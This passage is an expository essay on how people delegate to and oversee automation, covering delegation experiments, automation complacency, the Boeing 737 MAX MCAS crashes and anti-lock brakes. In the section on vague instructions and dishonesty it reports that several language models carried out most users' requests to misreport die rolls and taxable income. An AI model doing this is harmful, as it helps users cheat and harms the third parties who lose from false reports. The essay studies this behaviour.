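If control matters to people for its own sake, they should accept a worse result to keep it. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) tested this in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* by letting people compare an algorithm with a human expert. In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. Each adviser promised a 3 or 21 per cent return, and either invested the money automatically or left the final decision to the participant. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The second experiment used £1 of real money. In the third, the advisers chose a partner for a date, with 75 or 95 per cent accuracy.

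The table gives the share of the variation in preferences that each feature of the algorithm explained.

| Experiment | Participants | Better result | Final say for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 211 | 25.5% | 1.4% |
| Investment with real money | 210 | 24.8% | 0.5% (not significant) |
| Dating | 210 | 10.1% | 14.8% |

Investors cared mostly about the return, while daters cared somewhat more about having the final say. Neither investment experiment found a significant overall preference for the expert or the algorithm. In the dating experiment, people slightly preferred the human matchmaker when both advisers gave them the same degree of control.

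The investment results show that most people would not give up 18 percentage points of return, the difference between 21 and 3 per cent, for the right to approve an investment. They may still value control, and might well have chosen it if the gap had been only one or two points. The final say is also worth less to an investor who knows nothing about shares than to someone who knows whom they find attractive.

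People may be more willing to delegate to a machine when a decision could lead to losses. Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that people delegated more to an AI than to another person, especially when losses were possible. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, also found a preference for the AI, but it was equally strong for gains and losses. Their 800 participants, mostly students, could give $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin supplements for seven children, or they could delegate the choice. In the loss version, they chose which of the two donations to destroy. Seventeen per cent delegated when the delegate was an AI, and 6.75 per cent when it was another participant. The prospect of a loss may have made no difference because the participants' own money was never at stake.

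A second experiment with larger German and American samples confirmed the preference, with 27.8 per cent delegating to an AI and 18.3 per cent to a person, though most people still made the choice themselves. When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9 to 29.7 per cent, but delegation to a person fell from 20.7 to 15.9 per cent. Surveys about imagined decisions may therefore underestimate how often people would delegate a real one to a machine.

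Hüholt and Szech suggest that people delegate partly to escape responsibility. People who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they delegated to an AI, but those who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate. People who could delegate to an AI rated its ability at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, the rating was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers had told nobody how the AI worked, and its ability did not depend on whether the money was real. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people think better of a machine because they want to use it. If so, low perceived risk is partly a result of wanting to delegate rather than a cause of it.

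Choices are only indirect evidence of perceived risk, because people may pick a machine for convenience or to avoid blame. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, asked 1,256 people directly how risky it would be to follow a financial chatbot's recommendation, using versions of the chatbot that were more or less human-like. On average, people who found it more human-like trusted it more and therefore thought its advice less risky. Among those who knew a lot about finance, however, a more human-like chatbot was associated with higher perceived risk. A name and a friendly manner do not improve financial advice, so perceived risk could fall among novices, who are the least able to notice bad advice, without any change in the actual risk.

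### How closely people check

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in a flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for engine faults, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of the missed faults than the other group did. When people only had to watch the engine, they caught nearly all the faults the system missed. Complacency may therefore depend partly on how people divide their attention. If so, telling busy operators to be more careful will achieve little unless they also have fewer other tasks.

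*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who monitored a simulated flight with and without an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it on the same events. Some students also followed wrong recommendations from the aid that contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

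The aid could still have been worth having. Suppose people respond to every event it flags but miss 41 per cent of those it doesn't. If it fails to flag a share x of all events, people with the aid miss 0.41x of all events, compared with 3 per cent for people without it. The aid therefore reduces the number of missed events if x is below 0.03/0.41, or about 7 per cent. It also reduces harm if the events it fails to flag are no more dangerous than the rest.

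Newer experiments also show that people check AI imperfectly. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. If people could always tell when the AI was wrong, the combination would have done at least as well as the better of the two.

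People accept wrong answers partly because they misjudge how often the AI is right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI to correct grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. Each participant decided 30 times whether to accept the AI's output or act independently, much as users do when they approve an AI agent's actions. The AI's accuracy differed between the tasks but was fixed within each. Participants' decisions depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI to be.

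Those beliefs changed in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified under Bayes' rule, which specifies how far new evidence should change a belief. For repeated successes and failures, the rule can treat a person's initial belief as a number of imaginary earlier cases. Suppose a user believes that an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it succeed in 8 cases out of 10. If the AI then gets only 5 of the next 10 answers right, the user should count 13 successes in 20 cases and lower the estimate to 65 per cent. Someone who updates half as much ends up at about 73 per cent and will probably check the AI's answers too little.

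Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. When participants' final estimate of the AI's accuracy in one task was 10 percentage points higher, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over makes sense when people know nothing else about the AI, but good grammar is weak evidence that it can plan a trip. If an assistant does many things well, people can therefore check it too little on the one thing it does badly.

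Slow updating can be compatible with algorithm aversion, in which a few mistakes are enough to put people off, because people may judge a machine more harshly than a colleague and still not lower their opinion of it as much as the evidence justifies. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people's reactions to a model's errors with their reactions to human errors, while Biswas and colleagues compared people's reactions with what the evidence justified.

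### Automation and the willingness to take risks

Automation may also lead to risk compensation. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment using a common laboratory game in which players inflate a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns a small sum, but players lose the balloon's earnings if it bursts before they stop. Chen and Zhang were interested in the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects.

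In the first experiment, 55 students pumped some balloons by hand, and a computer pumped the others every 0.3 seconds until the student pressed a key to stop. Among balloons that didn't burst, students stopped after 17.0 pumps on average by hand and 14.8 with the computer, so automation made them more cautious. This caution may have reduced their earnings. The balloons burst at a random point between the 2nd and 45th pump. If all these points were equally likely, stopping after k pumps would earn k(45 − k)/44 units on average, which is highest at 22 or 23 pumps. Stopping after 15 pumps instead of 17 would lower the average from 10.8 to 10.2 units.

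Students may also have stopped early because reacting takes time. If a student needs 0.3 seconds to press the key, the computer adds another pump before it stops. The second experiment avoided this problem because the computer pumped at the same speed for every balloon and only the start differed. The 43 students stopped after 20.5 pumps on average when the computer started pumping without them, and after 21.7 when they chose the moment but the computer chose the key. They felt more in control the more they decided themselves. But when they chose both the moment and the key and felt most in control, they did not stop significantly later than in the other conditions. The evidence that feeling in control makes people take more risks is therefore fairly weak.

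In the third experiment, a warning appeared for 80, 50 or 20 per cent of balloons, and the 51 students knew which rate applied. They stopped after 37.4, 34.6 and 32.5 pumps respectively. Chen and Zhang conclude that more reliable automation increases risk-taking, but the warnings also contained useful information, because they appeared when a balloon had reached between 45 and 55 per cent of its capacity. A student who saw a warning at the 20th pump could work out that the balloon would burst between the 36th and the 44th. With more frequent warnings, students could safely pump further, and they did not burst significantly more balloons, so their risk compensation was a harmless response to a real improvement.

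The effect of reliability also depends on the type of error. An earlier study cited by Chen and Zhang found that people felt more in control when automation was less reliable, but the system in that study gave false alarms, while Chen and Zhang's failed to give warnings. Two systems with the same reliability figure can therefore differ in ways that matter to the user.

### Vague instructions and dishonesty

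Delegating may change what people are prepared to do, so a machine that does exactly what its user wants can still cause more harm than the user would have caused alone. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a die-rolling task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls and received one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. The ten rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60.

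In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it, which they instructed in one of three ways. Some wrote rules that specified what to report for each possible roll. Others trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The honesty rates were almost the same in both studies.

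| Who reported the rolls | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participants themselves | 95% |
| A machine that followed their rules | about 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples they chose | about 50% |
| A machine with a goal they set on the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by people's wish to think of themselves as honest, which is harder to do while cheating openly. Anyone who writes the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" has spelled out a lie. Turning a dial towards profit leads to the same false reports, but the user never has to say what the machine should do and can claim not to have asked for any particular lie. Vagueness cannot explain everything, because honesty also fell by 20 percentage points when people had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected.

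The way the researchers counted honesty may exaggerate the effect of the dial. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would appear honest 14 per cent of the time, close to the 15 per cent observed. Someone who chose the position next to full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than the 15 per cent figure.

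When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for machine and human agents, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, and they did not ask machines for significantly more of it. A similar experiment, in which participants had to declare their earnings for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross, found only a small difference. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents 85.0 per cent.

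Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. A company that replaces a human assistant with a program can therefore lose a safeguard it never had to design, the assistant's reluctance to cheat. A general reminder about honesty did little to stop most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best, but a developer would have to write one for every task. Newer models have replaced all four, so these rates may no longer apply. The results for rules, examples and the dial do not depend on the quality of language models, because the machines in those studies were simple programs.

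Delegation can also make people behave better, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game in which group members must together contribute enough money to avoid a likely loss for everyone. A selfish program may cause its own user heavy losses in this game, while a dishonest program in the die task only makes its user richer. Whether delegation encourages selfishness may therefore depend on whom the selfishness harms.

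### Small stakes, short sessions and rare failures

People had very little money at stake in much of this behaviour. Lying about the dice could earn them at most 25 cents, and there was no punishment. Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. A manager who might go to court has more reason to be honest, but also more reason to prefer a vague goal to a written rule that could serve as evidence. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Their participants also saw the rolls on a screen rather than in private, which tends to make people more honest. The share of honest people in the experiment is therefore a poor estimate of the share in an office. The comparison between the ways of instructing the machine is more informative because participants in the first study were assigned to them at random.

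Online samples can resemble the general population in age, gender and ethnicity, but they rarely consist of people who do the task for a living. A radiologist or a pilot has training, colleagues and a licence to lose, which may lead them to check a machine more carefully. They may also reject good advice, as the experienced forecasters did. Judges who see a risk score before deciding on bail are in a similar position. Half-hour experiments also cannot show how skills change over years, or whether people check less carefully after a machine has been right a thousand times.

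Rare failures are particularly hard to study in experiments. If a machine fails once in 1,000 decisions, a participant who makes 30 decisions has a 97 per cent chance of never seeing a failure. Even the 7,200 decisions in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues would include only about seven failures. Researchers therefore make their machines fail much more often than a company would tolerate, so participants have more reason to stay alert than real users do. Evidence on how people respond to a failure they may meet once in a career has to come mainly from systems in use.

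## The Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner entered service in May 2017. Its flight computer ran a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on three flights. One crew landed safely. The other two lost control, and the crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes.

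### What Boeing handed to the software

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to its existing 737 because it believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. The 737 sits low, so engineers had to mount the engines further forward and higher. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month inquiry by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how this affected the aircraft's handling. When the nose was already high, engine thrust tended to raise it further. This could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift and the aircraft starts to fall. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although US rules require a smooth force.

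MCAS was meant to correct this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that tilts the nose up or down. Pilots normally make this adjustment, called trimming, with switches on the control column. When they were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, exceeded a threshold. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their switches, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the measured angle was still too high.

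MCAS directly controlled a narrow task. The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Boeing had already built a version with more safeguards for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, had less power to move the stabiliser and moved it only once per activation. Pilots could also switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

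### From a false reading to a dive

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight it read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the right. The US accident investigators' report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) describes that flight. The captain's control column shook throughout, warning of a stall, and alerts appeared because the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and the cycle repeated.

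A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. Afterwards the captain reported the speed and altitude alerts, but not the use of the switches.

The next day another crew flew Lion Air flight 610 in the same aircraft. The pilots extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped the nose-down commands, but the commands resumed when they retracted the flaps. MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command until the last few, which they corrected only partly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

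On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off and showed 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the right one. MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain corrected only part of the movement. After another nose-down command, the crew used the cut-out switches, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim commands, which suggests the crew had switched the electric trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS acted again and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

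Investigators disagreed about how much to blame MCAS. According to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*, the Ethiopian authorities named its activation as the only probable cause. The NTSB objected that a bird had most likely broken off the sensor's vane, and that Boeing had told airlines about MCAS four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Some were problems outside the software, such as the incomplete defect report after the previous flight (KNKT, *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia*, 2019).

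These explanations are compatible. Better maintenance or a faster response might have prevented either crash, but damaged sensors are common enough that a designer has to expect them. The House Transportation Committee cites at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged such sensors on American aircraft. MCAS could react to such a fault by repeatedly pushing an airliner towards the ground.

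### How Boeing estimated the risk

American certification rules grade failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and require stronger protection against more severe failures. The failure of a single part should never cause a catastrophe. Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it would be rare and might make the aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload. Because of that grade, Boeing did not have to give MCAS a second sensor.

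The grade depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would quickly notice the stabiliser moving, trim against it and, if it kept moving, follow the memorised procedure for a "runaway stabiliser". It assumed they would take four seconds to react. That time was consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, but an international panel of aviation authorities later found no studies to support the guidance.

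Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser and not the sensor fault that might cause it. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with a shaking control column or conflicting speed and altitude readings at the same time.

Even under these conditions, one Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to deal with the fault and judged the result "catastrophic". Another took about four seconds. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the hazard grade, since some pilots might not recognise the problem quickly enough. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. The session involved a steep test turn rather than normal flight, and two pilots are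 too few to estimate how many crews would fail. But the result was a good reason to test more pilots, with all the alarms switched on.

In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS much stronger because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. The company let MCAS work at lower speeds and raised the limit on how far each activation could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Two full activations could now move it by 5 degrees, which would have taken nine at the old limit. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that two activations without a correction made the control column too heavy to move.

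After pilots tried the stronger version of MCAS in a simulator, Boeing kept the hazard rating at "major" without redoing its analysis of single and multiple failures. It also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one. An engineer raised concerns, and that June a colleague replied that repeated activation was not a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim, as happened on both flights that crashed.

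Hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign.

Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, because it wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system, because a new function might require more certification work and training. Boeing replies that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. Its chief executive at the time said that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft,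 not every detail of its systems.

Few people seem to have fully understood MCAS. By November 2016 the FAA had left 79 of 91 certification plans to Boeing's staff. The chief engineer who approved MCAS told the committee that he had not known it relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly or could be catastrophic if a pilot reacted slowly. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that FAA engineers did not fully understand the system until after the Lion Air crash.

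The committee's senior Republicans were less critical. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, they say the FAA followed its certification process but relied on assumptions that it and Boeing must now re-evaluate. The FAA's draft review also found no violation of its rules. If that is right, a manufacturer could follow every required step and still badly underestimate the risk, because no step required anyone to check how real crews would respond.

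### Fifteen more crashes

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive in response to the Lion Air crash, according to FlightGlobal. It told pilots how to respond if a false sensor reading caused repeated nose-down trim, but did not mention MCAS. The FAA then analysed the remaining risk, finishing on 3 December. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA predicted 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nothing else changed, for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The House committee gives the period as 30 years and the expected toll as more than 2,900 deaths.

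The estimate assumed that pilots would nearly always cope. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA expected 99 of 100 crews to respond correctly within ten seconds. If A is the number of false activations over the fleet's lifetime and f is the share of crews that fail to recover, the expected number of crashes is

N = A × f

The FAA's figures (N = 15.4 and f = 0.01) imply about 1,540 false activations (A). The table shows how the number of crashes changes with f, the share of crews that fail. The last column is a rough estimate for the seven months until July 2019, when the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix. It spreads the risk evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 to 45 years, then applies it to the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019.

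| Share of crews that fail | Expected crashes over the fleet's lifetime | Expected crashes before the planned fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | about 0.02 |
| 10% | 154 | about 0.2 |
| 50% | 770 | about 1 |

Under the FAA's assumption, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2 per cent. The decision to keep the aircraft flying is easier to understand from this figure than from the figure of 15 crashes. But if one crew in ten failed, the chance was closer to 20 per cent, and the second crash came after three months.

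Two of the three crews who faced a false activation crashed. If 99 per cent of crews could cope, the chance of at least two failures in three would be about 1 in 3,400. This comparison is not quite fair to the FAA, because its estimate applied to pilots who had received the emergency directive, and only the Ethiopian crew flew after it was issued. Still, one of the two crews known about in December 2018 had already crashed, and the crew that survived had help from a third pilot.

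Steve Dickson, who headed the FAA when the analysis became public, defended the decision not to ground the MAX immediately. According to Aerospace America, the agency had believed that the emergency directive was sufficient. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that "pilots are part of the system" and that the agency relies on them to do certain things. Less than a month before the second crash, the FAA had told the committee's leaders that the first was a "one-off". Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents, and asked why the FAA had not grounded the MAX immediately. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, after every other aviation authority had done so.

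Later reviews criticised the method more than the FAA's compliance with it. HSToday reports that the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the crashes followed its usual risk process. But the inspector general also found that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on human factors, according to AVweb. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that an expert panel made 13 recommendations for improving the process, though the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel. The FAA's estimate, given to a tenth of a crash, thus depended on a pilot success rate that the agency had little data to support.

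### Pilots as a safeguard

Boeing and the FAA both counted on pilots to catch nearly all errors by the flight-control software, MCAS, no matter how it failed. But the sensor fault that triggered MCAS also made the control column shake and the speed and altitude readings disagree, which made the pilots less likely to identify the error.

The pilots of Lion Air 610 also did not know that MCAS existed, and its behaviour did not closely match the runaway they had trained for. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to ten seconds, stopped when the pilots trimmed against it and started again five seconds later. An alert meant to warn crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. Bainbridge warned that designers leave people to take over when automation fails, and these pilots had to take over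 from a system Boeing had not told them about.

The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air crew but not much more time. By the time they found the right switches, the aircraft was badly out of trim. Aviation Week notes that regulators had required airlines to give pilots written instructions but not formal training. Reading a procedure does not prepare pilots as well as practising it while alarms are sounding. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, so inexperience does not explain the crashes well, although the Ethiopian first officer had only 207.

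All 387 aircraft had the same software flaw, but it had no effect until a sensor failed on a particular aircraft. Each crash therefore had its own local causes, such as a faulty repair or a bird strike, which made the shared flaw easy to mistake for a one-off. A common-mode error can stay hidden in this way when it needs a separate trigger each time.

The redesigned software depends less on the pilots. According to Boeing, MCAS now activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot override it with the column. Requiring the sensors to agree makes false activations rarer, and the other limits make them less dangerous even if the crew reacts slowly. The grounding lasted 20 months, and the 737 MAX is in regular airline service as of 2026.

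### Air France 447 and the airline safety record

In June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. The pilots raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. According to the NTSB, French investigators concluded that the failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the problem quickly or find the right procedure. The A330's autopilot disconnected when its measurements became unreliable, which seems safer than continuing to act on a false measurement, as MCAS did. But handing control back is safe only if the people taking over can work out what is wrong in time.

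These accidents happened while flying was becoming much safer. In a briefing paper for a hearing on the MAX, the House Subcommittee on Aviation (2019) cites an FAA figure that the risk of a fatal commercial airline accident in the United States had fallen by 95 per cent since 1997. That figure excludes the two MAX crashes, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

Automation probably accounts for much of the fall, but the figure does not show how much. Airliners already had autopilots and flight-management computers in 1997, so the figure does not compare flying with and without them. Engines, training, maintenance and the reporting of near-misses also improved. Some of the most useful devices only give advice. On most airliners, pilots still have to pull up themselves after a terrain warning, and climb or descend themselves when the collision-avoidance system advises it.

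A common argument for automation is that people cause most accidents. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and the industry that found human performance was still the dominant factor in accidents, but the study drew particular attention to crews who responded incorrectly after a malfunction. Counting these cases as human error exaggerates how many accidents automation would have prevented, because the equipment had failed first. The study called for aircraft that made errors less likely and tolerated them better.

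The airline record is a strong argument against going back to flying without automation, but it is weak evidence that a new function such as MCAS is safe. MCAS had been in airline service for only 17 months when the first aircraft crashed, and most of the flights counted in the 95 per cent figure were on aircraft without it.

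## Anti-lock brakes, driver assistance and driverless taxis

Airliners crash so rarely that researchers can hardly measure how a single automated function changes the risk. Cars crash often enough for researchers to compare crashes per mile with and without automation. The amount of driving that people can delegate also varies widely. Anti-lock brakes take over one operation for a few seconds in an emergency. Driver assistance steers and controls the speed while a person supervises, and a driverless taxi operates with nobody behind the wheel.

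### Anti-lock brakes and the Munich taxis

When a driver brakes hard on a slippery road, the wheels can lock, and the driver can no longer steer. Drivers used to learn to pump the pedal to prevent this. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) does it for them by releasing and reapplying the brakes many times a second. The driver still decides when to brake and where to steer.

ABS works well on test tracks. In a track experiment by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, drivers with ABS crashed significantly less on wet surfaces than drivers with conventional brakes. *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998) cites a forecast that fitting ABS to every car in Germany could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent.

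*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without ABS and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment matters because people who pay extra for better brakes may already be more careful drivers. Based on Wilde's theory that drivers have a target level of risk, the researchers expected ABS to make no difference in the long run, because better brakes do not change how much risk drivers accept.

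Cabs with and without anti-lock brakes (ABS) crashed about equally often, but in different ways. In 1985 and 1986 the researchers also measured acceleration and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes. They identified six ways drivers compensated for the better brakes, such as paying less attention because they felt safer. According to Wilde, observers who rode as passengers found that drivers with ABS took bends more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

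This is good evidence that drivers changed their behaviour, but weaker evidence that the change cancelled the whole benefit of ABS. Wilde counts 747 accidents in the study. If each group had about half of them, the margin of error on the ratio of their crash rates is about 15 per cent either way, so the study could easily have missed a 10 per cent reduction. Wilde also reports that crashes were equally severe with and without ABS, but Evans interprets the results as showing that ABS prevented worse crashes than it caused, which would mean that total harm fell.

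Later insurance data also showed little overall benefit from ABS. Evans reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses American insurance claims, found no change in how often or how badly cars with ABS crashed. In Canada, ABS reduced the number of claims by 9 per cent but raised the average claim by 10 per cent, so insurers paid out about as much as before. NHTSA concluded that an increase in single-vehicle crashes had almost completely offset the advantage of ABS in passenger cars.

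Evans, who worked for General Motors, looked for the reason by comparing types of crash. He chose seven of the company's models that had no ABS in 1991 and came with it as standard in 1992. In Texas, the cars with ABS had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones, while those without it had 1,219 and 4,865. The ratio of wet to dry crashes was therefore lower with ABS by a factor of

(579/3,118) / (1,219/4,865) = 0.74

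Some of this difference had nothing to do with ABS. The ratio for other 1992 models was also lower, at 0.90 times that of their 1991 versions. Dividing 0.74 by 0.90 gives 0.82, so ABS reduced the risk on wet roads by about 18 per cent, assuming that it made no difference on dry ones. The table gives the combined results for five states, with one standard error.

| Type of crash | Change in relative risk with ABS |
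|---|---|
| Any crash on a wet road | −10% (± 3) |
| Hitting a pedestrian | −22% (± 11) |
| Running into the car in front on a wet road | −32% (± 8) |
| Another car running into the back on a wet road | +30% (± 14) |
| Overturning | +39% (± 16) |

The crashes from behind can be explained without risk compensation, because a car that stops sooner leaves less room for the driver following it, even if its own driver is as careful as before. Overturning is harder to explain. Drivers with ABS may go faster, or they may swerve in a panic and leave the road because the wheels still respond to the steering. NHTSA's track experiment found that drivers sometimes steered too much, but few left the road as a result.

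Some drivers may also fail to use ABS properly. A British survey by the transport research organisation TRL found about 3 per cent fewer accidents with ABS, a difference that was not statistically significant. Older men and women had more accidents with it, even if they knew how it worked. TRL suggests that younger men may be physically better able to brake hard enough.

The engineer Fred Mannering and his colleagues followed drivers in Washington State for five years from 1992. They concluded that risk compensation was enough to cancel the modest benefits of both airbags and ABS, Purdue News reports. But these drivers had chosen their own cars, unlike the Munich taxi drivers. Evans also cites a study of fatal crashes in which ABS increased the risk to a car's occupants and reduced the risk to other road users. Peltzman had described the opposite pattern, in which occupants were safer but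 more pedestrians died, so ABS does not fit well with the simple account that protected drivers endanger everyone else.

### Driver assistance

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 2 systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, steer and control the speed, but the driver has to stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. Level 3 systems let drivers stop supervising until the car signals them to take over, and very few cars have them. Level 4 cars need no supervision in certain places and conditions.

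The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising a Level 2 system is monotonous and wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Bainbridge thought people were bad at this kind of job, watching a machine that rarely needs intervention.

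There is little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. In 2024 the institute and the Highway Loss Data Institute published studies of Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing sign that it made the cars safer. Automatic emergency braking does much better. According to the driverless taxi company Waymo, it halves crashes in which a car runs into the one in front. These are about a quarter of all crashes, so it prevents roughly one crash in eight.

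Emergency braking may do better because it acts only when the driver has failed to brake. The driver's ordinary work stays the same, so the substitution assumption is nearly true. With partial automation, the machine does the ordinary driving instead, and the person has to catch its failures.

The clearest official findings on driver attention concern Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on attention were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely, and that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It then opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, because cars with the new software had also crashed.

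These figures can't be turned into a crash rate because companies have to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. A thousand crashes could mean a high or low rate, depending on how much drivers use the system. The figures do show that warnings alone did not keep every driver attentive. In 2026, Level 2 systems still depend on the driver watching the road the whole time.

### The fatal test drive in Tempe

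Supervision can fail even when it is someone's job. On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to drive without supervision, but during tests an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

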